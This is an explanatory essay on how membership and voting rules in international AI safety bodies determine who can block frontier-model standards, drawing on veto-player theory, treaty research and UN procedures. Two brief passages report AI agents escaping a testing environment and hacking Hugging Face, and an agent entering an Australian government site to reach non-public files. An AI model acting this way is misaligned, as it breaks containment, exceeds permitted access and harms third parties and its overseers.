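# Membership and Veto in the International Governance of Frontier AI Developers

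## What an international AI safety body decides, and what counts as a veto

An international AI safety body is an organisation in which several governments, several companies, or both, agree on common rules for the most capable AI systems. Proposals for such bodies multiplied during 2026. In September, 22 political leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which urges UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross certain capability levels. In the same month, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reported to be planning their own standards body.

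Any international AI safety body needs a list of members and a rule for counting their votes. Together, these determine who can block a safety standard, which here means a shared rule on how developers test, secure, release or slow down frontier models. Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of capability, and a frontier developer is a company or state project that builds them.

### Who builds frontier models

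In late 2026 the frontier developers are mainly a few American companies, with Chinese developers some months behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives late November scores from Artificial Analysis, a research firm that rates models across a wide range of tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had 47, and models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between. The other main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu).

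Estimates of how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download and run, lag behind closed ones vary. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that in July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, the gap could now widen to nine months because Washington has tightened access to rented chips and American companies have made distillation (training one model on a stronger model's output)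 harder. None of these estimates covers companies' private models, which, as Raschka points out, may have reached the same scores earlier.

For the choice of members, the location of these companies matters more than the exact number of months. Between them, the US and Chinese governments have direct legal authority over every company named so far, and neither signed the September call. Britain and France were also missing from the list at its launch, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The governments that signed can set conditions on what companies sell in their own markets, but they cannot send inspectors into a laboratory in California or Beijing without local permission.

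If China were left out and only American developers had to withhold a dangerous capability, a downloadable Chinese model might offer the same capability a few months later, and the standard would have achieved little beyond that delay. Including China could bring Moonshot and DeepSeek under the standard, but it would also give the Chinese government a say in what the standard contains. The same trade-off applies more sharply to the United States because its companies lead.

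A list of leading developers also goes out of date quickly, so a body that fixed its seats by rank would soon have the wrong members. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September.

### The decisions such a body might take

Someone first has to decide which models count as frontier models, and a developer whose model falls outside the definition has no need to block anything later. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body whose rules would cover every frontier-class model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights are open, but would exempt start-ups and academic systems. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes the plan and its clearest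 gap, which is that Hassabis did not explain how a body anchored in the United States would compel Chinese developers to submit their models. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch by early 2027, would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, relays reporting by The Information that Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round, and that some people in the industry fear the authority could become a barrier to competitors.

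The body also decides what to test for. Hassabis wants a review of up to 30 days before release, with tests for cyber and biological capabilities and for deceptive or autonomous behaviour. A body can also set rules on how developers report safety incidents, who may work as an auditor, and how much access an outside evaluator gets. These details matter because an evaluator with a week of ordinary customer access and one with an employee's permissions could run the same test and learn very different things.

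The heads of the three leading American developers all want outside testing, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* found that they disagree on whether a failed test should stop a release and who should decide. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency, like the US aviation regulator, with the power to block releases from the start. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would begin with voluntary reviews and later require models to pass before they can be sold in the American market. Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers a US-led international forum that certifies countries and companies.

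Finally, a body might decide whether development must slow down. Amodei argued for an industry slowdown in an essay published on September 12, 2026, and Altman and Elon Musk supported him, but the leaders who signed the September call did not ask for one. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and holds that each company should answer for its own products. The AI Security Institute's warning in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a system, supports extending a body's oversight to development. In July, for instance, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI software, and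 a check at release comes too late for an incident of that kind.

### Adopting a standard, making it binding, enforcing it

Adopting a standard means agreeing on its text. Making it binding means giving someone a legal duty to follow it, and enforcing it means checking compliance and imposing consequences for failure. An opponent who loses at one step can try again at the next.

The signatories of the September call agreed on a text within a single diplomatic season, but they created no agency, defined no capability thresholds and placed no duty on any developer. An older example of agreement with limited reach is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. All 193 member states adopted it in 2021, according to *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper, but the United States, which has the most advanced developers, was not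 a member then and rejoined in 2023 without adopting it.

Six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups went a little further on November 9, 2026. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Prime Minister of Canada, commits them to strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". If a national authority declines to recognise a standard, the declaration does not oblige companies under that authority to follow it, whatever the other signatories think.

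Enforcement is often the least developed part of a plan. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that the three companies had modelled their authority on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government oversight, but that nobody had yet set out the authority's enforcement powers. The AI Security Institute does not seek to mandate requirements. The White House's accord with six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) does set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agree to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance a month later. Deadlines make a broken promise easier to see, but they don't ensure that the company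 faces any consequences.

### Formal veto, blocking minority, de facto veto

A formal veto is a member's right, written into a body's rules, to block a decision alone. The best-known example is the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can defeat a substantive resolution by voting against it.

A blocking minority is the smallest group of members whose refusal defeats a proposal. The group blocks by its size, so no member needs a special right. If the 20 countries and the European Union behind the September call formed a body of 21 equal members that decided by a two-thirds majority, a proposal would need 14 votes, and any eight members could block it.

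A de facto veto is a power, not written in the rules, to make a standard ineffective by refusing to join, leaving, or withholding something the standard needs. Meta could have one over the planned Standards Authority. If it stayed outside, the authority's members would have to pay for testing and accept delays while a large competitor did not, and they might weaken or drop the rules. Whether they would is uncertain and depends on how burdensome the rules are and how close Meta is to the frontier at the time.

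A de facto veto can be hard to distinguish from ordinary lobbying. Before the companies turned to self-regulation, the White House had drafted an executive order for an AI regulator run jointly by government and industry. 李 relays an account that the draft stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected in public. Stan attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the administration. Both accounts may be true, since outside objections can reduce support inside an administration. Neither Zuckerberg nor Huang had a vote, and these reports don't make clear whether they stopped the order or objected to one that was already failing.

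### Blocking a rule and blocking a release

A veto's effect on safety depends on what the body is voting on. A veto over proposals to tighten a standard is generally an obstacle to safety, because when one member blocks a new test, the old tests stay in force and developers carry on as before. But a body may also vote on whether to approve particular models, and a veto can then keep a dangerous system out of use.

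In June 2026 the United States acted twice to restrict access to frontier models, and no other country voted on either decision. On June 12 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The block lasted about three weeks and, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, ended after Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the government broader early access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early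 access* reports that later in June OpenAI delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 and limited it to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

What a veto protects depends on the default, meaning what happens if the body fails to decide.

| Proposal before the body | Result if a veto stops it |
|---|---|
| Add a test that models must pass | The weaker set of tests stays in force |
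| Remove a test that models must pass | The stricter set of tests stays in force |
| Approve a model, where release requires approval | The developer may not release it |
| Halt a model, where release requires no approval | The developer may release it |
| End an agreed pause in development | The pause continues |

The two rows on releases have opposite outcomes, even though they involve the same model and could involve the same objecting member. Hassabis's plan would move from one row to the other as it matured. While reviews are voluntary, a developer can release a model unless someone finds a way to stop it, but once a model must pass review to enter the American market, a deadlocked board keeps it out.

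A veto over releases can also be used for purposes other than safety. A government could use it to favour its own companies, and a company with a seat could use it against a rival. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the June letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and Altman objected to "the government picking the customers". Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a block is justified or arbitrary when no grounds are given.

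It is also unclear how long blocking a release helps. If rivals are three months behind and do not answer to any member of the body, they may release the same dangerous capability themselves. But nobody outside the company can distil a model they cannot use. American security agencies said in September that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models through distillation, though several Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on it. If the agencies are right, blocking a release would also slow rivals, and the measured gaps between public releases would understate the time gained.

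### Four kinds of membership

The Carnegie paper predicts that several AI institutions will exist side by side, some open to all governments, some limited to a few, and some that also include companies and civil society groups. Bodies that developers run themselves are a fourth kind to compare.

A body open to all states, such as the World AI Cooperation Organization that China has proposed, admits governments whether or not they host a frontier developer. A small club of states, such as Altman's US-led forum, selects its members and reserves some benefits for them. In a body of firms, such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, developers write their own rules, with or without a government supervisor. A mixed body gives seats to both governments and companies. Both signed the Paris declaration, but the signatories have not yet adopted a voting rule.

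## How the number of members and the voting rule decide who can block

Suppose every member of a body has one vote and the body adopts standards by consensus, so a standard passes only if no member objects. Let p be the chance that each member accepts a standard, and assume members decide independently. The chance that all n members accept is then pⁿ. This chance falls quickly as the body grows, even when each member is very likely to accept.

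| Members | Chance of consensus if p = 0.95 | Chance of consensus if p = 0.99 | Refusals that block under a two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 97% | 2 |
| 9 | 63% | 91% | 4 |
| 29 | 23% | 75% | 10 |
| 193 | 0.005% | 14% | 65 |

The last row shows a body the size of the United Nations. For it to have an even chance of reaching consensus, each state would have to be about 99.6% likely to accept.

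The right-hand column gives the blocking minority when a standard needs the support of two thirds of all members. If the body counts only the votes cast, abstentions make the blocking minority smaller. In a body of 29, one or two objectors can no longer block a standard, and a standard is almost certain to pass when p is 0.95.

Under a two-thirds rule, though, a larger body can also be less likely to adopt a proposal. If each member is only 60% likely to accept, the chance of adoption is 65% with three members, 48% with nine and 21% with 29. In a large body the share of yes votes stays close to each member's chance of accepting, so popular proposals pass and unpopular ones fail. Under consensus, a large body is likely to reject even popular proposals.

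### What the independence assumption hides

Governments often refuse for the same reasons as their allies. If the 29 members form blocs of 10, 10 and 9, and each bloc votes as one, only three independent decisions remain, so the chance of consensus rises from 23% to 86%. Under the two-thirds rule, the same blocs lower the chance of adoption from near certainty to 90%, because either bloc of ten can defeat a proposal alone.

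The calculation also assumes a fixed text, but negotiators can raise p by weakening the standard until the last objector accepts it. If each UNESCO member had been 95% likely to accept the recommendation on AI ethics, independently, the odds of unanimous adoption would have been about 1 in 20,000. They all adopted it, and it was easier to accept because it was not legally binding. A consensus body may therefore adopt many texts, but its voting rule will make them less demanding.

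The voting rule may also affect p. Under consensus, a government that mildly dislikes a standard may stay silent to avoid standing alone against its allies, which raises p. But a government that knows the others need its agreement may hold out for a concession, which lowers p. The formula doesn't show which effect is larger, so predicting what a body will adopt requires knowing what its members want.

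### The laxest member sets the ceiling

In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) calls an actor a veto player if the status quo cannot change without its agreement. He argues that political change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move further apart, and as each one becomes more united internally.

*Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) compares national governments by their number of veto players, the actors who must all agree to a new law. It puts the United States and Italy among the countries with many, because the president, the House and the Senate must all agree in the United States, and several coalition parties must agree in Italy. Britain and Greece have only one each. In an international body that decides by consensus, every member is a veto player.

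In an example of the theory, a line measures the strictness of a safety standard, and 0 is the status quo of no standard. Three members have ideal standards of 2, 6 and 8, and each accepts any proposal at least as close to its ideal as 0 is. The member at 2 therefore accepts anything up to 4, the member at 6 anything up to 12, and the member at 8 anything up to 16.

Under consensus, no standard stricter than 4 can pass. Tsebelis calls the set of outcomes that can replace the status quo its "winset", which here runs from just above 0 to 4. Under majority rule, two votes are enough. If the member at 8 proposes 8, the member at 6 votes for it because it prefers 8 to having no standard, and the body adopts 8.

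In this last case, the member at 8 gets its ideal only because it makes the proposal and the others must take it or leave it. If they could amend it, the members at 2 and 6 would both vote to replace 8 with 6. Tsebelis calls the member that makes take-it-or-leave-it proposals the agenda setter and argues that its power shrinks as the winset shrinks. This holds in the example, where the choice of proposer can move the outcome between 2 and 8 under majority rule but only between 2 and 4 under consensus.

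Now let new members join, while the member at 8 still makes the proposal.

| Members' ideal standards | Strictest standard under consensus | Result under majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 2, 5, 6, 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 1, 2, 6, 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 5, 6, 8 | 2 | 8 |

A new member at 5 changes nothing, because it accepts everything that the member at 2 accepts. A new member at 1 halves the ceiling under consensus. Under majority rule, it also lets the two laxest members block together, because a majority of four is three. A fifth member at 5 brings the result back to 8.

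With the status quo at 0, the consensus ceiling is always twice the laxest member's ideal. Adding a hundred members with ideals between 2 and 8 would leave the ceiling at 4, but adding one that wants no standard would lower it to 0. The laxest member's position therefore matters more than the number of members. Size still matters indirectly, because a body that admits every applicant is more likely to admit a very lax one. A club that rejects such applicants can grow without lowering its ceiling.

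The order of decisions also matters. Suppose the three original members agree on a modest standard of 2, planning to tighten it later. The member at 2 now has what it wants and will veto every change, so the body never reaches the 4 it could have had at the start. Demis Hassabis's proposal to begin with voluntary model reviews and make them mandatory later would run into this problem if the second step needed everyone's consent. A body that plans to tighten its standard later needs to agree at the start on a rule that lets it do so over one member's objection.

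If the body had adopted 4 at once, it would also be stuck there, since the member at 2 would veto anything stricter and the other two would veto anything weaker. Tsebelis takes no general view on whether such stability is good, because that depends on whether one likes the status quo. It is a problem for AI standards because models keep improving while the text stays the same, so a standard that was adequate when members adopted it may give less protection each year.

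Side deals can raise the ceiling. Tsebelis leaves out cases where someone offers a veto player something in return for accepting an outcome it would otherwise reject, but states do make such deals. A member at 1 might accept a standard of 4 in exchange for chips or early access to models. The ceiling can also be lower than a delegate's position suggests, because one member can have several veto players. If a standard needs new American legislation, for example, the House and the Senate have to accept it too.

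### The cost of deciding and the cost of being outvoted

States sometimes choose consensus even though it gives the laxest member so much power. *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, explains why. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, someone choosing a voting rule before knowing what the group will vote on weighs two costs, both of which depend on how many members must agree.

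Every voting rule involves two kinds of cost. The first is the expected cost of decisions that go against you, which Buchanan and Tullock call external costs. It is highest when any single member can act for the whole group, and it falls as the rule requires more members to consent. It reaches zero at unanimity, because you can refuse anything that would harm you. The second is the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rises with the number of consents required, very steeply near unanimity. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two.

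The steep rise comes from bargaining. When a proposal needs only some of the members, the others can ignore one who asks for too much and turn to somebody else. Under unanimity, every member's consent is essential, so each can demand most of the gains in return for it. Another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, separates this effect from the effect of numbers alone. Fifteen consents are harder to collect in a body of 15 that requires unanimity than in a body of 29 that decides by majority, because the larger body has 14 possible replacements for anyone who holds out.

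The chapter gives the example of zoning in some American towns, where owners of 20% of the nearby property can block a change in how a plot may be used. A developer therefore needs consent from the owners of the other 80%. This is much easier than getting consent from all of them, because a stubborn owner can't be sure enough neighbours will join his protest, so he may accept modest compensation instead of holding out for as much as possible.

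The example below compares a state that hosts frontier developers with one that hosts none, using invented numbers for a body of nine members with equal votes. Both states face the same bargaining costs, but the cost of being outvoted is five times as high for the host state.

| Votes needed, out of 9 | Cost of reaching agreement | Cost of being outvoted: host / non-host | Total: host / non-host |
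|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 40 / 8 | 41 / 9 |
| 6 | 2 | 30 / 6 | 32 / 8 |
| 7 | 5 | 20 / 4 | 25 / 9 |
| 8 | 9 | 10 / 2 | 19 / 11 |
| 9 | 16 | 0 / 0 | 16 / 16 |

The host state does best under unanimity and the other state under a two-thirds rule. Buchanan and Tullock reach the same conclusion about property, arguing that people who might lose something very valuable will refuse any rule that falls much short of unanimity. The United States could lose a good deal, including tax revenue and a lead it considers important for defence, if other governments could halt its companies' models. It will want a veto, or enough votes to block, before it joins.

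A state without frontier developers has more to fear from delay. Its citizens remain exposed to accidents and misuse of models built abroad while the body argues. If the table included that risk, the state might prefer a simple majority. But a state that hopes to build its own frontier models could be outvoted on a licensing rule that shuts it out of the market, so it might want as much protection as the United States does.

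A host state may also accept less than a veto if it badly needs an agreement. If Washington came to believe that only a common standard could restrain Chinese developers, it would have to weigh the risk of being outvoted against the risk of having no standard. Its choice would depend on its outside option, meaning what it expects to get if it stays out. Buchanan and Tullock mostly set aside the possibility of staying out because they were writing about citizens, who can't easily leave their country. Governments can decline to join a body, which gives their demands more force than the table suggests.

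According to *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a divided group has a hard time reaching unanimity, but its members fear each other too much to accept a less demanding voting rule. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that such a group should decide fewer things together. For the United States and China, that would mean a short list of joint decisions, perhaps limited to incident reports and a few dangerous capabilities, with each government deciding the rest for itself.

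Under the same chapter's test for group size, a group should add another jurisdiction as long as the harm it would cause from outside is greater than the added difficulty of making decisions with it inside. China passes easily because of its open-weight models. A state with no frontier developer and no large data centres can do little harm from outside, so the case for admitting it to a consensus body is weak. But admitting it adds much less difficulty if it has one vote among many and no veto.

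### How international organisations vote

In *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (2014), the law professors Eric Posner and Alan Sykes applied this reasoning to existing organisations and found all the major voting systems controversial and unsatisfactory in some way. They blame the selfishness of powerful states less than the difficulty of designing a rule that lets a group decide efficiently and also protects each member's legitimate interests.

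Their classification of voting rules has five dimensions. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal literature review for a series on a possible international AI project, quotes it:

- **Distribution of votes.** Each state has one vote, or some states have more than others.
- **Strength of the rule.** A decision may need a simple majority, a supermajority or consensus.
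- **Chambers.** States with similar interests may form separate groups, each of which must approve.
- **Authority.** The body's decisions may or may not be binding, and they may concern large or small matters.
- **Type of decision.** A body may have one rule for procedure and another for substance.

States can accept a voting rule that lets others outvote them if the decisions aren't binding. The UN General Assembly takes most decisions by majority, and large states accept this partly because its resolutions don't bind them. In Forethought's account, the powerful states expected to be outvoted and made sure in advance that the resolutions wouldn't be binding. An AI body could similarly let a majority recommend test methods but require consensus to order a model halted. Few governments would then fear being outvoted, but the decisions with the largest effect on safety would remain the easiest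 to block.

According to Forethought, Posner and Sykes expect groups of similar states, and states that place a high value on the future, to accept rules that require fewer votes. This is probably because a state can tolerate losing one vote if it expects to win others later. That reasoning may hold less well for frontier AI, because a government has little reason to accept a loss if it believes that one decision could settle who leads in a decisive technology.

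Forethought also summarises a dataset of 266 intergovernmental organisations by Daniel Blake and Autumn Lockwood Payton. About 45% used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted votes. Unanimity was more common in small organisations and in security organisations. This fits Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning, since agreement is easier to reach in a small group and a state has more to lose from being outvoted on security. An AI safety body would probably resemble a security organisation in this respect, at least for its frontier members.

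In a survey that Forethought also cites, about 1,000 delegates from some 50 organisations rated problem-solving lower where decisions needed consensus. This suggests that consensus rules may make organisations less effective, but the result is hard to interpret. Delegates were judging their own organisations, and states may choose consensus precisely when the problem is already difficult.

Lockwood Payton (2010) observes that almost all international organisations have voting rules in their charters, yet many often decide by consensus instead. The written rule may still affect what members agree to, even if they never vote. In the example with members at 2, 6 and 8, suppose the body seeks consensus but can fall back on a majority vote that would produce 8. The member at 2 would then do better to accept a compromise at 6 than to force a vote. Without the fallback, that member can hold the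 others to 4.

### Whether wider membership means weaker standards

If standards can be no stricter than the laxest member will accept, a small group of committed states should be able to adopt stricter standards than a large group. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a version of this argument in 1998, holding that agreements that start small and add members later tend to become deeper (demand more of their members) than agreements that start large.

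*Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) illustrates a model with eleven states around a shared body of water. The states are numbered from least to most by how much pollution they want to allow, and they vote on a single limit for all members. Under majority rule, the middle member gets its preferred limit. That member is the sixth state if all eleven join, but the third if only the five cleanest join, which makes the limit much tighter. (The original model uses a two-thirds rule, which does not change the point.) The smaller treaty does not limit pollution by the six dirtiest states.

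Gilligan replies that the trade-off comes from setting one limit for every member, and many treaties set different limits for different members. Suppose two states care about clean water and a third does not. The third wants a loose limit for itself but would be glad to see the other two pollute less, so they gain nothing by loosening their own limits to please it. A treaty that gives the third state a loose limit, still below its current pollution, can leave all three better off.

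He tests this in a bargaining model. Each state has a preferred level for its own pollution and wants the other states' pollution to be zero. One state proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each member, and the treaty takes effect only if all the invited states accept. If one refuses, pollution continues at the old level and bargaining goes to another round, possibly with a different proposer. After agreement, members punish cheating by returning to their old pollution levels for a time.

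Gilligan gives a numerical example with five states. Without a treaty, four of them would each choose a pollution level of 1 and the fifth would choose 2, for a total of 6. He compares a treaty among all five with one that leaves out the fifth.

| Pollution level | Treaty with all five | Treaty without state 5 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, the proposer | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| States 2, 3 and 4, each | 0.11 | 0.33 |
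| State 5 | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| Total | 2.18 | 3.47 |

The wider treaty also requires deeper cuts from states 2, 3 and 4. When state 5 cuts its pollution, the others benefit, so the proposer can ask them for larger cuts and they will still sign. Each of those cuts also benefits the other members, so the proposer can ask for still more. When Gilligan instead requires one limit for all, that limit is a weighted average of what the members want. There may then be no treaty that every state would sign, in which case agreement requires leaving out the dirtiest ones.

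The model's main weakness is its assumption that one refusal stops the whole treaty. State 5 would be better off outside, where it could benefit from the others' cuts without making any itself. It signs only because the others will not go ahead without it. Gilligan acknowledges that real treaties usually take effect once enough states have ratified them, so a state can often stay out and still benefit.

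Gilligan's historical cases are consistent with his model. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main postwar trade treaty, began in 1947 with 23 members, about 60% of the world's market economies at the time. It soon admitted India, one of the most protectionist. Gilligan finds no sign that its founders worried about such members making the agreement shallower. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer took effect in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of the world's consumption of chlorofluorocarbons, and it allowed members different levels. In Europe's monetary union, by contrast, a single currency meant one money supply for everyone, and governments did argue over whether a hard core of members should go first.

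Gilligan uses these few well-known cases to illustrate his theory. European integration fits neither side neatly, because the European Union grew and deepened its cooperation at the same time. Gilligan suggests that it managed this partly by asking members to recognise each other's rules instead of adopting identical ones, as it had once asked them to do.

Later research has also moved away from a simple trade-off between depth and participation. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) call the idea "too simple and probably misleading" because depth has several parts, including how specific an agreement is. An AI standard could be very specific about tests and still have no inspections or penalties. A government might accept specific tests but reject these, so there may be no single answer to whether it would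 accept a "deep" standard.

By contrast, Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that the trade-off does exist when a large group of states negotiates its first trade agreement together, because the members want different things and this discourages deep commitments. They expect the trade-off to disappear in follow-up agreements. An AI safety body would be a first agreement among states that disagree strongly, which is where they expect the trade-off to appear.

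How long an agreement lasts may matter too. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models a choice between narrow, deep, long-lived agreements and broad, shallow, short-lived ones. In the model, a coalition that starts small can grow large over time. A small AI club might likewise grow if states outside it find joining worthwhile.

### Different obligations in an AI agreement

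Some AI obligations could easily differ between members. States with frontier developers could require tests before release and protect model weights from theft. States with large data centres could report big training runs, and all other members could share information about incidents. A member with no frontier developer would then have no reason to object to the cost of strict testing, because the testing requirement would apply only to other members.

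Separate obligations take longer to negotiate than common ones. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, describe the problem as a choice between two kinds of waste. A single agreement offers all states the same terms, even though some would have complied for less. Separate agreements fit each state better but require a negotiation for each one. That is manageable with a few frontier states, but a body with 193 members would probably have to sort them into a few classes, and states would then argue over which class they belonged in.

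Other rules lose their purpose when members apply them differently. If governments agree to pause development above a certain capability level, but one government has a higher limit, its companies can take the lead, and the others probably wouldn't keep their own pause for long. For these rules, the trade-off between breadth and depth applies again, and one lax frontier state can keep the standard low for every member.

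Gilligan's result also depends on how harm adds up. In his model every state's pollution hurts the others, so state 5 gains when its neighbours pollute less, and that gain is its reason to sign. Some AI risks depend mostly on the weakest safeguard anywhere, such as the risk that one careless developer releases a model that helps people make a biological weapon. If that is the main danger, the state with the weakest safeguards would gain very little from stricter rules elsewhere. To get it to sign, the other members would have to offer it something besides their own restraint, such as chips, market access or help with security.

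## Standards set by bodies open to all states

A body that any state may join will probably have some members that want no safety standard at all, and if the body decides by consensus, any one of them can block a standard. Supporters of open membership accept that risk, or look for voting rules that reduce it, because they expect that if only a few states write a standard, the others will ignore it.

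### The case for including every state

UN Secretary-General António Guterres is the most prominent advocate of this view. In *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*, a speech at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, Guterres (2026) argued that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Because AI systems cross borders, he wants countries to take common approaches to testing, risk assessment and responsibility. He warned at a summit in India that incompatible technical standards could raise costs and weaken safety, according to The Statesman's *UN chief Guterres calls for Science-led global AI governance* (2026).

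Frontier AI can harm states that have no developers of their own. The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that, according to Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website in June 2026 and reached non-public files. Australia has no frontier developer and no vote on how OpenAI tests its agents. In July, Guterres opened the first UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva and described AI as an experiment on whole societies without their consent.

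Supporters also argue that a government has no reason to follow a testing standard it had no part in writing, for example by stopping local companies from hosting a model that failed the test. The Indian Express opinion column *AI global governance needs China to sign on* warns that a regime without China would become a Western club and prompt China to build a rival bloc with its own standards.

These arguments support some rules better than others. Incident reporting needs the help of many governments, because incidents can happen anywhere. Testing before release mostly needs the very few governments that can compel developers to submit their models. Australia might be safer under a strict American law it had no part in writing than under a weak global standard it helped write.

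Including all states also changes the agenda. In Shanghai, Guterres spent as much time on access as on safety. He said that a third of humanity is still offline, called for affordable computing power and promised recommendations for a global AI fund. Help with access may be the main reason for a government with no frontier developer to join, and other members can offer it in return for that government's vote on safety.

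### Where the veto lies at the United Nations

The UN has several ways to adopt a common standard, and an opponent has much more power in some of them than in others.

The Security Council has five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) and ten elected members. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a substantive decision needs nine votes in favour and no veto from a permanent member. Abstaining does not count as a veto. Even if all five permanent members vote in favour, a proposal needs the votes of four elected members, so any seven elected members can block it together. This route is attractive because the Charter obliges every UN member to carry out the Council's decisions, including those without a vote.

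The Council has occasionally used this power to make general rules. In 2004 it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all states to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. The permanent members gave up little, since the resolution did not restrict their own arsenals. A ban on helping such groups build biological weapons with AI might pass for the same reason. But a testing standard for frontier AI would apply mainly to American and Chinese companies, and either government could veto it.

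In the General Assembly every state has one vote and none has a veto. Most resolutions need a majority of the votes cast for or against, and "important questions", such as recommendations on peace and security, need two thirds. The Assembly can only make recommendations, except on matters such as the UN's own budget.

CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that in November 2026 one of the UN General Assembly's main committees approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The draft calls for wider access to AI for developing countries and warns against a few companies and states monopolising it. It also supports the UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue, according to РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). The draft passed with the support of only 41%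 of UN members because abstentions don't count as votes cast. Under a two-thirds rule it would have needed 91 of the 136 votes cast and would have failed. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December, but its decision will not require developers to change anything.

A UN conference can also negotiate a treaty, often by consensus. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva works by consensus, so in 1996 India alone was able to stop it from adopting a treaty banning nuclear tests. The treaty's supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it, including India, which hasn't signed, and the United States and China, which haven't ratified. India can therefore still keep the treaty from taking effect, even though it could not block the text in the General Assembly.

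| Route | Who can block | Effect of an adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Any permanent member, or any seven members | Binds all UN members |
| General Assembly, ordinary question | As many members as vote in favour | Recommends |
| General Assembly, important question | More than half as many members as vote in favour | Recommends |
| Treaty conference by consensus | Any participant | Binds the states that ratify, once the treaty takes effect |

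So far the UN's work on AI has produced advice and discussion. In August 2025 the General Assembly set the terms for the Global Dialogue and the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026), the panel warned in June 2026 that AI could cause catastrophic harm and was developing faster than governments could adapt. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that commitments made in international bodies up to mid-2025 were also non-binding, and that states made the decisions, although companies and civil society groups took part in the discussions. Only a few states participate continuously in the most important forums, so most governments can have little influence even in a body open to all of them.

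### The attempt to remove the veto over atomic energy

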